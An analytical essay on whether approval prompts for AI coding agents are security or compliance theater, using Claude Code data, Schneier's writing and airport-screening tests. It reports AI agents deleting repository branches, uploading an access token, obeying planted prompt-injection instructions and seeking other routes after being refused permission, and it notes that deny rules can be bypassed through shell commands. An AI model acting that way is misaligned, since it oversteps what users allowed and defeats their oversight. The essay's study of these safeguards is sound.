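# Are AI Agent Approval Prompts Security Theater or Compliance Theater?

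## What approval prompts do and why they are called theater

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse an AI agent's action before the agent takes it. Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to install and run a software project. The agent reads a few files, then stops and displays the next command it would run, `python3 setup.py`. The developer, who has seen dozens of similar prompts that day, clicks "allow" and returns to other work. The command runs, and a log records that a person approved it.

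Some critics call that click security theater because it reassures the developer while stopping little harm. Others call it compliance theater because its main use is the log entry, which can show an auditor or a court that someone approved. The two complaints often appear together, but either could be true of a prompt without the other, and different evidence bears on each.

### What the person sees and can choose

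An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a person's task, for example by running commands, sending messages or buying things. Krebs on Security (2026), a long-running security news site, describes agents as autonomous programs with access to the user's computer, files and online services. An agent's mistake affects the user's files directly, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which has no effect until a person follows it.

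Much of the public data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the product's default as "purposefully conservative" because every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) needed a person's approval. The prompt gives that person one last chance to stop a harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists what can go wrong without this check. An agent may go beyond what the user asked for, trying to be helpful. It may misjudge how much a command will affect. It may obey instructions planted by an attacker in a web page or file, an attack known as prompt injection. In principle it may also pursue a goal of its own, though the company says it does not currently see this in practice. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that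 misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

The simplest answers to a prompt are to allow the action once or to refuse it. Refusal blocks the command, but the agent still has its task. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gives the example of an agent set on deleting and rebuilding a database. When it is told that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to get the same result. Brandwine gets better results by also telling the agent why the action would do damage.

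A user can also choose "don't ask again" or write a standing rule to permit a whole class of actions in advance. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, as a developer explains in Atomic Object's *Permission Fatigue Is a Security Risk*. A deny rule therefore always overrides an allow rule, even when the user has turned prompts off. But deny rules cover less than they appear to. A rule that stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file of passwords doesn't stop a shell command from opening the same file. Allow rules can also permit too much. A rule allowing any command that starts the Python interpreter lets the agent do anything a Python program can, which in practice is nearly everything.

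The last choice is to switch the prompts off. In Claude Code, the setting is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which users have nicknamed "YOLO mode". The programmer Simon Willison says it feels like a completely different product because a user can leave the agent with a hard problem and do something else, whereas the default mode required constant attention and an approval every few steps. An assessment of how much protection prompts provide has to count the users who switched them off because they found them tiresome.

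### Security theater

The phrase "security theater" comes from *Beyond Fear*, a 2003 book by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Schneier accepted that a countermeasure should make people feel secure as well as protect them, but he criticized those that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Barry Popik quotes the passage in *Security Theater*, a history of the term. The term spread with the airport measures that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. By 2007 even Kip Hawley, who ran the US agency that screens air passengers, was applying it to the agency's ban on cigarette lighters, which was about to be lifted.

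*Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) gave the definition that most writers now use: security theater reassures people "without doing anything to actually improve their security". Schneier's example was the photo-ID check in an office building lobby. A uniformed guard checking each visitor's card looks like security, but a visitor who means harm can have a card too. Schneier wrote that nobody has ever explained why verifying that someone has a photo ID provides any security.

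If "without doing anything" is taken literally, almost no agent prompt is theater, since people do refuse some actions. In the looser common usage, a measure is theater if it makes people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. The tests for how little it does are whether it catches the threat, whether it reduces harm or only moves it elsewhere, whether anyone measures and fixes its failures, and who gains or loses by it.

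Schneier also argued that theater spreads because frightened people want something done, their leaders want to be seen doing it, and the measures that work are largely invisible. Kevin Drum, replying in Mother Jones, thought the demand for a visible response was permanent, so security experts should learn to make effective measures compelling. Something similar may happen with agents. Approval prompts are visible to users, while Wang, Li and Tian (2026) suggest in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that automatic checks on an agent's intentions may be slow to win adoption partly because users cannot see them.

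### Compliance theater

Compliance theater is a procedure that an organization keeps mainly to show auditors, courts or customers that it met a duty, whether or not the procedure reduces the harm it is meant to prevent. It produces a record for them to review, often months later. The blog post *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (digidai, 2026) describes the pattern in personnel decisions. An AI system makes a recommendation, a manager clicks "approve", and the employer "treats the person's click as evidence that judgment occurred". Sometimes the manager did exercise judgment, but the record looks the same when the manager had neither the time nor the authority to disagree.

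Approval prompts can be one kind of theater without being the other. A hobbyist who approves an agent's commands at home has no auditor, so those prompts can be security theater but not compliance theater. In a company where every engineer knows that nobody reads the prompts, they reassure no one, but the company may still keep them for the log, which would make them only compliance theater.

Keeping a record of approvals is not itself theater. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers to log each human approval with a timestamp and the reviewer's identity, and to give the reviewer enough context to make an informed decision. The suspicion of theater arises when approvals are logged but reviewers don't get that context. Some sellers of approval tools emphasize the records. For example, hoop.dev advertises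 "provable compliance" and evidence already structured for auditors.

### The charge that prompts do not protect

Most arguments that approval prompts are security theater start from habituation, the fall in attention to a signal that is frequent and usually harmless. Brandwine gives the example of a hospital emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, becomes less disciplined and eventually leaves a real emergency unanswered. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people who approve agent actions. They "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic puts it. Claude Code users allow well over nine in ten prompts, but that figure alone doesn't distinguish careless approvals from sensible approvals of harmless commands.

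In *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, the human-AI interaction researcher Changkun Ou (2026) classifies this fatigue as a security vulnerability rather than an annoyance. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls approval of each action "a formality". But it also reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often, so some of them are still watching the agent even though they no longer review each action.

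Mario Zechner, who built a coding agent called pi, argues in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) that the security measures of other coding agents are "mostly security theater", because security is pretty much lost once an agent can write and run code. This argument applies even if users never tire of prompts. Pi runs without routine approval prompts by default. AI Engineer's summary of Zechner's 2026 conference talk gives a milder reason for that choice, that repeated confirmations of shell commands are not a sufficient universal security model. The milder claim is much easier to accept, but prompts can be insufficient and still be worth having.

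The command in the opening example, `python3 setup.py`, illustrates Zechner's criticism. It looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, which even a careful reader of the prompt can't see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command to argue that prompts show commands when users need to know the effects on their files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A request to send a message looks harmless to someone who has forgotten that the agent opened a confidential file ten steps earlier. The paper proposes keeping the confirmation step but reorganizing the evidence shown there, so it accepts much of the criticism but not Zechner's remedy.

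Zechner's sentence also covers more than prompts. Wang and colleagues describe the default of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a container cut off from the network, which limits what a bad command can reach whether or not anyone is paying attention. If the container works, it is not theater, but that would not show whether asking users to approve commands works.

Wang and colleagues at UCLA make the fullest case for keeping people involved. Of the 21 agent systems they examined, all in commercial or public use as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Their central argument is that only the user knows what the user wants. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify most of what an agent might do along the way, and whether it is safe to delete a project's temporary files depends on how that person works. A better model cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down, and a second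 model set to check the first may be misled by the same planted instructions.

This argument supports asking people for approval more strongly than it supports asking them at every step. Wang and colleagues say that a request to rework a login system can trigger dozens of prompts and that users turn into "OK-button machines". They still credit run-time approval with a strong guarantee, because every sensitive action waits for explicit consent. But the guarantee is only as good as the judgment behind the consent, which critics doubt. Wang and colleagues' clearest case of a user stating an intention directly is a written rule that confines the agent's reading to one folder, which software can enforce while the user is away.

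They also treat the popularity of human approval among developers as evidence that it works. This seems weak evidence, since according to Schneier, visible measures spread whether they work or not.

The developer kjetiljd offers a more modest defense, conceding that most people approve everything but saying the prompts "forced you to see what the agent was about to do", and that without them it is easy to lose track of one's own project. Prompts could help developers understand their projects in this way even if they caught few dangerous commands. After a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice which an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company evidently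 still trusts some human review, though having a senior colleague read a finished change is different from having a developer click through prompts in the middle of a task.

### The charge that prompts move the blame

The charge of compliance theater comes from different writers, many of whom discuss human review of AI in general. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting "humans in the loop" amounts to "liability laundering" and called instead for human accountability at every stage of development. A column in SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a "checkbox problem", in which oversight means ticking compliance boxes without meaningful control over the automation. In legal scholarship, Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that a statute could eliminate "human liability shields", people whose place in the process protects a company from liability.

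In *The Permission Prompt Is a UX Bug*, the engineer Tian Pan (2026) applies the charge directly to agents. Pan argues that the audit log records an approval nobody thought about, and that when something breaks, the inquiry stops once it is clear that the user approved the action. An earlier post by Pan (2026) describes a compliance story resting on "a click that no longer means anything". Pan's claim concerns what the record proves, so a few dangerous commands caught by prompts would not refute it. The claim also does not establish why companies adopted prompts. A vendor may have meant them as protection and found the log convenient afterwards.

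Defenders of approval prompts answer that someone must be able to show who authorized what. Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that securing agents requires verifiable human authorization. Brandwine criticizes repeated approvals but also wants records. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so that logs show the agent acting on behalf of a named employee, and whoever deployed the agent is accountable for any outage it causes. Both sides want the log to name a person, but they disagree about whether that should be the person who approved the action or the person who started the agent.

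### Where prompts remain

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In automated review, a model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but wanted more independent confirmation of its defenses against planted instructions.

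Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The dispute is now mostly about which actions should wait for a person. AWS would pause an agent only for high-risk operations where human judgment changes the outcome. Pan would sort actions by whether they affect anything outside the agent's workspace and whether anyone can undo them, and would keep prompts rare enough that seeing one is a reason to look. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on, but the user has to recognize such a change before the agent makes it.

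## Criteria that separate theater from protection

People who call approval prompts theater rarely say what evidence would change their minds. *Beyond Fear* (Schneier, 2003) gives five questions for judging a security measure. What are you trying to protect? What are the risks to it? How well does the measure reduce those risks? What new risks does it create? How much money, convenience or freedom do people give up for it? Schneier also advises readers to look into the agendas of whoever proposes a measure, because people often want security measures for reasons unrelated to security.

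Those questions help a buyer decide whether a measure is worth its price. Someone who calls a measure theater is making a narrower claim, that it appears to protect people and doesn't. Five criteria bear on that claim:

- Detection: does the measure catch the threat?
- Effect: is there less harm than there would be without it?
- Displacement: does the harm move elsewhere or change its form?
- Feedback: does anyone measure the failures and fix them?
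- Incentives: who gains from the measure, and who bears the loss when it fails?

### Detection, and why an approval rate settles nothing

The best evidence that a check detects threats is a covert test, in which a tester plants a known threat among the items a checker reviews without telling the checker which one it is. Repeating this many times gives a catch rate, the share of dangerous items that the check stops.

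A catch rate can mislead in two ways. Someone who refuses every request catches 100% of harmful actions but leaves the agent unable to do anything, so the catch rate means little without the share of harmless actions that the same person refuses. The test items may also be easier than the real threats. A command that plainly erases a disk is much easier to catch than `python3 setup.py` when the script contains malicious code.

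Arguments about prompts more often cite the approval rate, the share of all prompts that people allow. Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful person reads them all and refuses exactly those 30. A careless person reads none of them and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts. But since only 3% of the prompts are dangerous, the careless person's 30 refusals stop an average of 0.9 dangerous actions, and there is roughly a 40% chance that they stop none.

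Anyone who knows how many prompts were dangerous can use the approval rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate. If 100 prompts had been dangerous instead of 30, a person who refused only 30 could have caught at most 30% of them. In ordinary use, nobody knows how many prompts are dangerous. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that a rate this high means many of them are clicking reflexively. The company may well be right, and a covert test it ran supports the conclusion, but the careful person in the example would also approve 97%.

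### Effect

A check can detect threats well without making anyone safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters for AI, warns against mistaking a component's better performance for a safer system. Its example is a more accurate image classifier, which may also perfect an automated surveillance system. With agents, the problem can be as mundane as a refused command that counts as a successful detection even though the agent then gets the same result another way.

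Measuring a safeguard's effect requires comparing the harm that occurs with and without it, ideally by assigning people or places to the two conditions at random. When that experiment isn't possible, the next best thing is an explicit estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how an AI developer might make one for safeguards against misuse of an AI assistant. The developer first estimates the risk in a world without the assistant, based on how much time an attack takes and how many people would be willing to spend that time. It then estimates the risk with an unprotected assistant, which saves attackers time. Finally, it tests how much time the safeguards add to an attack and recalculates the risk. Subtracting the first estimate from the last gives the risk that the protected assistant adds.

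Both methods work poorly when the harm is rare. In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier contrasts a new burglar alarm, which a society can judge by its crime rates, with a new national antiterrorism system. If there were no attacks before the system and none after it, nobody can tell whether it worked. Similarly, a company whose agents have never deleted a production database may have good approval prompts or may have been lucky.

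Whether prompts reduce harm also depends on the alternative. An agent with approval prompts might cause less harm than an unrestricted agent but more than one confined to a container. Critics and defenders of prompts can both be right if they have different alternatives in mind.

### Displacement

*‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’* (Nettle, Nott and Bateson, 2012) shows why an evaluation of a security measure has to include what happens outside the places it covers. The researchers put up signs with a pair of staring eyes and a warning to thieves at the three places on Newcastle University's campus with the most bicycle thefts. The signs could not detect anyone, and the university added no cameras or patrols. Over the next year, reported thefts at those places fell 62%, from 39 to 15, while thefts on the rest of the campus rose 65%, from 31 to 51. The campus total went from 70 to 68.

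Someone who looked only at the three places with signs would have judged the signs a great success. A standard statistical comparison of places with and without signs also made the signs look more effective than any of 41 evaluated camera systems. Nettle and colleagues point out that this comparison counts each displaced theft twice, as a gain at the signs and as a loss elsewhere.

Making crime harder in one place doesn't always push it somewhere else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures of this kind and found that displacement was the exception. Where it did occur, it was usually smaller than the gain. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary of the review, researchers who looked for displacement saw it 26% of the time, and 27% of the time they saw crime fall nearby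 as well. Displacement therefore has to be measured, and the mere possibility of it doesn't show that a measure fails.

Attackers, agents and users may all adapt to approval prompts. The agent may look for another route to its goal, and users may switch the prompts off. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper about AI in scientific publishing, adds that sophisticated participants may learn to get around a control while ordinary users still have to deal with its false alarms. With agents, an attacker who plants instructions can rephrase them until they look routine, while an honest developer still has to click through every prompt.

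### Feedback

The US ban on cigarette lighters in aircraft cabins lasted two years. According to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), Hawley's screening agency dropped it as a waste of resources, because a terrorist could set off a bomb with small batteries instead. The ban may have been theater, but the agency eventually examined it. An organization with good feedback routinely tests its checks, records what they miss, changes them and tests again, and an outsider can ask to see the results.

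Approval prompts give users very little feedback on their decisions. A developer who approves the theft of an access token will probably see the task finish normally, with no sign that approving it was a mistake. After a hundred such clicks, the developer has learned mainly that approving is harmless.

Even frequent feedback is useless if it measures the wrong thing. A company that checks every month whether its approvals carry a name and a timestamp is testing only its paperwork. Missing feedback doesn't prove that a measure fails, since a good lock protects a house even if the owner has never tried to pick it. But without feedback, nobody knows whether the measure works or finds out if it stops working.

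### Incentives

Incentives help explain where theater is likely to appear, but they are poor evidence that a particular measure is theater. In 2005, VeriChip announced that its electronic ankle tags for newborns had prevented an abduction from a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina. Shostack + Friends' *No Child Left Untagged* (2005), a post on a security blog, remarked that the story read like a press release. VeriChip had a reason to publicize the case, but the alarm may have worked as the company described. Profit is a reason to ask for better evidence. That evidence comes from contracts, budgets and liability rules, which show who pays for the measure and who pays when it fails.

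*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) presents a mathematical model of how incentives can produce too much visible security. The players are voters, a government and a terrorist organization. The government can spend money on measures that voters can see and that each guard against one tactic, such as checkpoints to prevent hijacking. It can also spend on measures that voters can't see and that help against many tactics, such as intelligence work. Or it can divert resources to its own benefit (rent-seeking).

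Voters can't easily tell a government that spends money on intelligence from one that keeps the money, so they can't reward that spending. They can hold the government to account for visible measures, so a government that wants to be re-elected buys more of these than would best protect the public. Terrorists then shift to tactics that the visible measures don't cover. The distortion is worse when terrorists have many tactics to choose from, because each visible measure covers a smaller part of the danger, and when the government cares much less about counterterrorism than voters do. Voters can reduce the problem by making re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less of it in areas other than security.

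In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government buys too many visible security measures because voters want real protection but can't see all of it. Unlike Schneier's account of how theater spreads, the model doesn't depend on fear or deception. The visible measures work against the tactics they target, so the model explains an excess of visible protection better than it explains measures that do nothing.

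Companies that sell agents have customers instead of voters, but some of the model's logic carries over. Customers see every prompt, and most can't judge how well a container isolates an agent, so vendors should have an incentive to keep prompts. Anthropic instead made automated review the default, but it also published test results to persuade customers that this less visible check was better. Publishing tests is one way to make a hidden measure observable, and it should weaken the incentive to keep prompts.

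### Weak, decayed and deterrent measures

A weak measure becomes theater only if people believe it protects much more than it does, or if someone keeps it to encourage that belief. Suppose a company tells its engineers that prompts catch about one dangerous command in seven, and so it also runs its agents in containers with good backups. The prompts are still weak, but nobody relies on them for more protection than they provide.

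Decay is different because the measure once worked. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) asks security experts to score practices partly on whether they will last after a successful launch, and lists staff stamina, worn equipment and complacency among the things that can undermine them. *The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19* warns that an anti-theft sign could lose its effect once people stop thinking about its message, and that a thief might wait for this to happen. The signs at Newcastle showed no such decline within the year, with eight thefts nearby in the first six months and seven in the next six. A single catch rate can't distinguish a decayed check from one that never worked, so a tester has to repeat the measurement over time. The distinction matters because shorter sessions or fewer prompts might restore a decayed check, while a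 check that never worked needs replacing.

Some measures deter without detecting anything, as the bicycle signs did. Others detect only some of the time and rely on uncertainty to deter attackers the rest of the time. The venue-security paper's rule of thumb is that adding a second practice at 30% of full strength provides about 30% of its full benefit, plus some deterrence, if it is applied at random. It adds very little if attackers can predict and avoid it. So low coverage alone doesn't make a measure theater.

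Approval prompts should be judged mostly by the harmful commands people catch, because deterrence is a weak justification for them. An agent that misjudges what a command will do isn't weighing the chance of getting caught. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page might weigh it, but loses almost nothing when a user refuses a command, since the page can still target other users' agents.

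### Whether theater requires intent

In his January 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier defined theater by a measure's purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". His 2009 definition concerns only what the measure does.

The argument for requiring intent is that calling something "theater" accuses somebody of knowingly putting on a performance. A reader of Schneier's blog objected in 2008 that the word implies deceit or fraud and asked for a more neutral term. If intent doesn't matter, an engineer who expected people to read the prompts is guilty of the same thing as a manager who knew they wouldn't.

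On the other hand, a false sense of safety is just as dangerous when it comes from an honest mistake. The ban on lighters, which followed an attempted shoe bombing, may have been sincere, but Hawley still called it theater. Intent is also hard to establish. A company may add a prompt because its security team wants protection, its lawyers want a record and its designers want to reassure nervous customers, and the prompt may have no single main purpose.

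Whether motives matter depends on which kind of theater is alleged. Prompts are security theater if they do little to improve safety, whatever the vendor intended. A charge of compliance theater is partly about purpose, but an organization's conduct can be evidence of that. If tests show an organization that its reviewers miss most threats, and it changes nothing but keeps citing their approvals to auditors, that is good evidence that the procedure is meant to satisfy auditors rather than stop threats.

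### The case for appearances

Schneier's 2007 essay also withdrew part of the earlier criticism. While visiting friends with a new baby, Schneier noticed that every infant in the hospital wore an electronic ankle tag that would set off an alarm if anyone carried the child out of the maternity ward. The US had seen about 233 infant abductions in 22 years, or roughly one for every 375,000 births, while one infant in 145 died. Schneier concluded that the tags were there mainly to calm the parents, and that this was a good use of a cheap device because the parents feared abduction more than the facts warranted.

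The other main example was tamper-resistant packaging, which drug makers introduced in the 1980s after someone poisoned Tylenol capsules. A poisoner with a syringe can get through the seal, but random poisonings were very rare and the public was badly frightened. In a later talk, Schneier said that the caps made people's feeling of security "more match the reality" (Udell, 2011, *A new appreciation of security theater*). Linux Magazine's *USENIX LISA* describes another talk in which Schneier advised technicians to use security theater in their own work.

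Under this argument, reassurance is useful only when people feel less safe than they are. Schneier said in the same essay that too much theater makes people feel safer than they are, and he still thought most theater was a bad trade. The 2009 essay moved away from theater again, recommending that leaders address people's feelings directly by acting unafraid.

Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, welcomed the revised view but called theater "still a kind of fraud". Glaskowsky also reported an objection from the audience at one of the talks that if the threat gets worse, people may keep the sense of safety that theater gave them and underestimate the new danger. This seems a small worry for drug packaging, since poisonings stayed rare, but AI agents' abilities and the access people give them change from month to month.

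Other comments on the 2007 essay questioned the example itself. Parents wrote that the tags slipped off their babies' ankles, in one case for long periods without any alarm. Others said that their hospitals also used the tags to avoid giving a baby to the wrong mother, which would make them a real safeguard against a more ordinary danger. An obstetrician with nearly 20 years of experience wrote that the tags were mostly there for lawsuits and insurance. Schneier had made a similar point, that theater can give a hospital real protection against a jury. A critic would call that compliance theater, because it protects the hospital.

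The argument that approval prompts are worth having for reassurance alone applies only to users who fear agents more than they should. These may include a nervous beginner who would otherwise refuse to try a harmless agent, but a developer who approves dozens of commands without reading them doesn't seem to need more reassurance.

### When reassurance does harm

A prompt that stops some dangerous actions can still do more harm than good if people who feel protected take more risks. They might let an agent work on a live database instead of a copy, or stop making backups. A short calculation shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit.

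Let *p* be the chance that an action is dangerous when there is no prompt, and *L* the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. The expected harm per action is then *pL*. With a prompt, people catch a share *c* of the dangerous actions, and the share that gets through is 1 − *c*. Let *p′* be the chance that an action is dangerous once the user feels protected. The expected harm is now *p′*(1 − *c*)*L*. The prompt does net harm if this is larger than *pL*, which happens when

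*p′*/*p* > 1/(1 − *c*).

Anthropic measured a catch rate of 13.6% in an experiment with paid testers. With *c* = 0.136, the right-hand side is 1/0.864, or about 1.16, so a 16% rise in the danger rate cancels the benefit. In the earlier example of 30 dangerous actions in 1,000, the prompt reduces the number that go ahead from 30 to about 26. But if the user grows bolder and the agent attempts 35 dangerous actions, about 30 go ahead, as many as with no prompt. False reassurance is mainly a problem for weak checks, because a check that caught half of the dangerous actions would do net harm only if the danger rate more than doubled, and one that caught 90% only if it rose more than tenfold.

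The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every dangerous action causes the same loss. If people are better at spotting the worst commands, prompts prevent more harm than the catch rate suggests. If the 13.6% that they catch account for half of the expected loss, the danger rate would have to double before the benefit disappeared.
- A refusal ends the danger. If the agent finds another way to do the same damage half of the time, the effective catch rate is 6.8%, and a rise of about 7% is enough to cancel it.
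- The catch rate stays the same as the danger rate changes, and the experimental figure holds in ordinary work.
- The number of actions stays the same. If people give agents more work because they feel protected, total harm can rise even when each action is no riskier than before, though the extra work has benefits too.
- Time spent on prompts and harmless actions refused by mistake cost nothing. Counting them would make prompts look worse.

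Researchers have long disputed whether people take more risks when they feel protected, an effect called risk compensation. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and on a baseball cap for others. The helmet group scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although a helmet could not have protected them from anything in the experiment.

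Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favorable to risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset the benefit of new car safety standards by driving more dangerously, but later work proved those results wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance*. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) rejected the worry that face masks would make people careless. They noted that critics had made similar predictions about HIV prevention drugs and the HPV vaccine, but that no such effect was discernible across the population. According to the University of Cambridge, they said the idea of risk compensation should be abandoned.

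That verdict may be too sweeping for approval prompts. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarizes a review by Hedlund that found risk compensation in some settings but not others. It depended on how visible the safety measure was, how much people thought it helped, whether they had a motive to change their behavior, and how much control they had. Prompts are highly visible, and developers have a motive to give agents more freedom and the power to do so. How much users think prompts help probably varies widely.

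A user study of AI agents, *Are You Sure?* (2026), found that security warnings can make people trust a system more. One expert user said a warning made them feel "more informed and cautious", and that this improved their sense of safety. If the warning made the user more cautious, *p′* would fall below *p* and the prompt would do more good than its catch rate suggests. If the sense of safety outweighed that caution, *p′* would rise. An experiment could show which happens by giving the same tasks to people with and without prompts and comparing the files, accounts and systems they let the agent reach.

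## How airport screening is tested

Schneier coined "security theater" to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens air passengers, according to *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026). Two kinds of evidence help test whether the label fits. Undercover testers have repeatedly carried guns and fake bombs through TSA's checkpoints, which shows how much screeners miss. Researchers have also studied what happened to hijackings after US airports began screening passengers in 1973, almost three decades before Congress created TSA. Their findings bear on whether screening prevents attacks. The undercover tests make screening look much worse than the hijacking research does.

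### What the testers got through

Covert testers at airports pose as passengers and carry a weapon in a bag or under their clothing. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, got the weapon past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

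That is a catch rate of about 4%. With only 70 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%, but even 12% is poor.

Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported on another round of tests. A source familiar with the results said screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The widely repeated 80% figure therefore began as a reporter's question. The same source said the results were better than in 2015.

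Neither figure is official, because DHS classifies the results. The DHS Office of Inspector General's public summaries from 2015 and 2017 don't give catch rates, though the second, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness*, confirms that the tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment. John Roth, the department's inspector general in 2015, came closest to confirming the first leak. In *TSA* (2015), a statement to a House committee, he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight airports tested. He blamed technology and procedures as well as human error, so the misses don't all show that screeners were inattentive.

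The leaks also leave out how often screeners stopped harmless passengers. Without that number, nobody outside the government can tell whether the improvement by 2017 came from better detection or from searching more people.

TSA prefers to cite what its officers find. It told Rahmanan that they identify thousands of prohibited items a year, such as a knife in a toothpaste tube and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. These finds can't show what share of prohibited items officers catch, because nobody counts the ones that get through.

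### How skilled the testers were

In 2013, John Pistole, then the head of TSA, told Congress that the agency's own testers were like "super terrorists" who knew its protocols exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. This is a reasonable objection, because testers who know a checkpoint's weak points measure how it does against an expert attacker. Most people who bring a weapon to an airport are not experts, and many have forgotten that it is in the bag.

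Suppose a checkpoint catches 5% of expert attackers and 60% of other attackers, and one attacker in ten is an expert. It would catch 54.5% of attackers overall, but a test that used only experts would give a rate of 5%. That 5% isn't an estimate of the average, but it is still useful because an expert may do the most damage and the test shows which weakness to fix first.

Pistole's objection doesn't apply to the 2015 result, however. Roth said that those tests used auditors "without any special knowledge or training", and Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* also says the testers were not especially skilled. If such auditors could get through 67 times in 70, the checkpoints were weak against amateurs too. The auditors did have an advantage over real amateurs, because they had little to fear from getting caught and so less reason to look nervous.

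### Why people miss rare threats

Part of the trouble is that screeners almost never see what they are looking for. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured how often people miss things that rarely appear. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool had learned to give up sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

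Other psychologists questioned whether this was a failure to see the target. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared if volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it too fast. But when Wolfe's group let volunteers do the same with more realistic pictures of baggage, many of the misses remained. Wolfe and colleagues later also found the effect in newly trained TSA screeners.

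Real bombs are far rarer than one bag in a hundred. TSA was screening more than 1.8 million passengers a day in 2015, by Roth's figures, and most screeners will never see a bomb that someone meant to use. The experiments don't show how often screeners miss threats this rare, but they give no reason to expect a lower miss rate than at one in a hundred.

Threat Image Projection is the industry's main answer to this problem. Software adds an X-ray picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag as it passes through the machine. A screener who spots the threat presses a button, and the machine reveals that it was fictional. If the screener lets the bag go, the machine displays a message that the image contained a threat. The machine logs each result, so a supervisor can see how many fictional threats each screener catches. In the late 2000s, TSA counted almost 70,000 electronic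 image tests a day.

Threat Image Projection makes threats seem less rare and gives screeners feedback on their mistakes, which they almost never get with ordinary bags. This should help, because Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. But the method tests only how well a person reads an X-ray image, so it would not have caught the failed pat-down in 2015. If the image library is small, screeners may also come to recognize the pictures, and a high score would then mainly reflect that familiarity.

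People who approve an agent's commands are also looking for rare dangers, usually without any planted examples to keep them alert.

### Whether TSA learned from its tests

A high miss rate is less damning if the organization finds its misses and fixes them. The most detailed public account of how TSA did this is *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

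TSA had two testing programs at the time. One used independent teams and methods designed with statisticians. In one round, its testers tried 280 times to get assembled explosive devices through checkpoints in carry-on bags. They did not tell the airport's security director they were there until just before they started. GAO judged this program's results sound.

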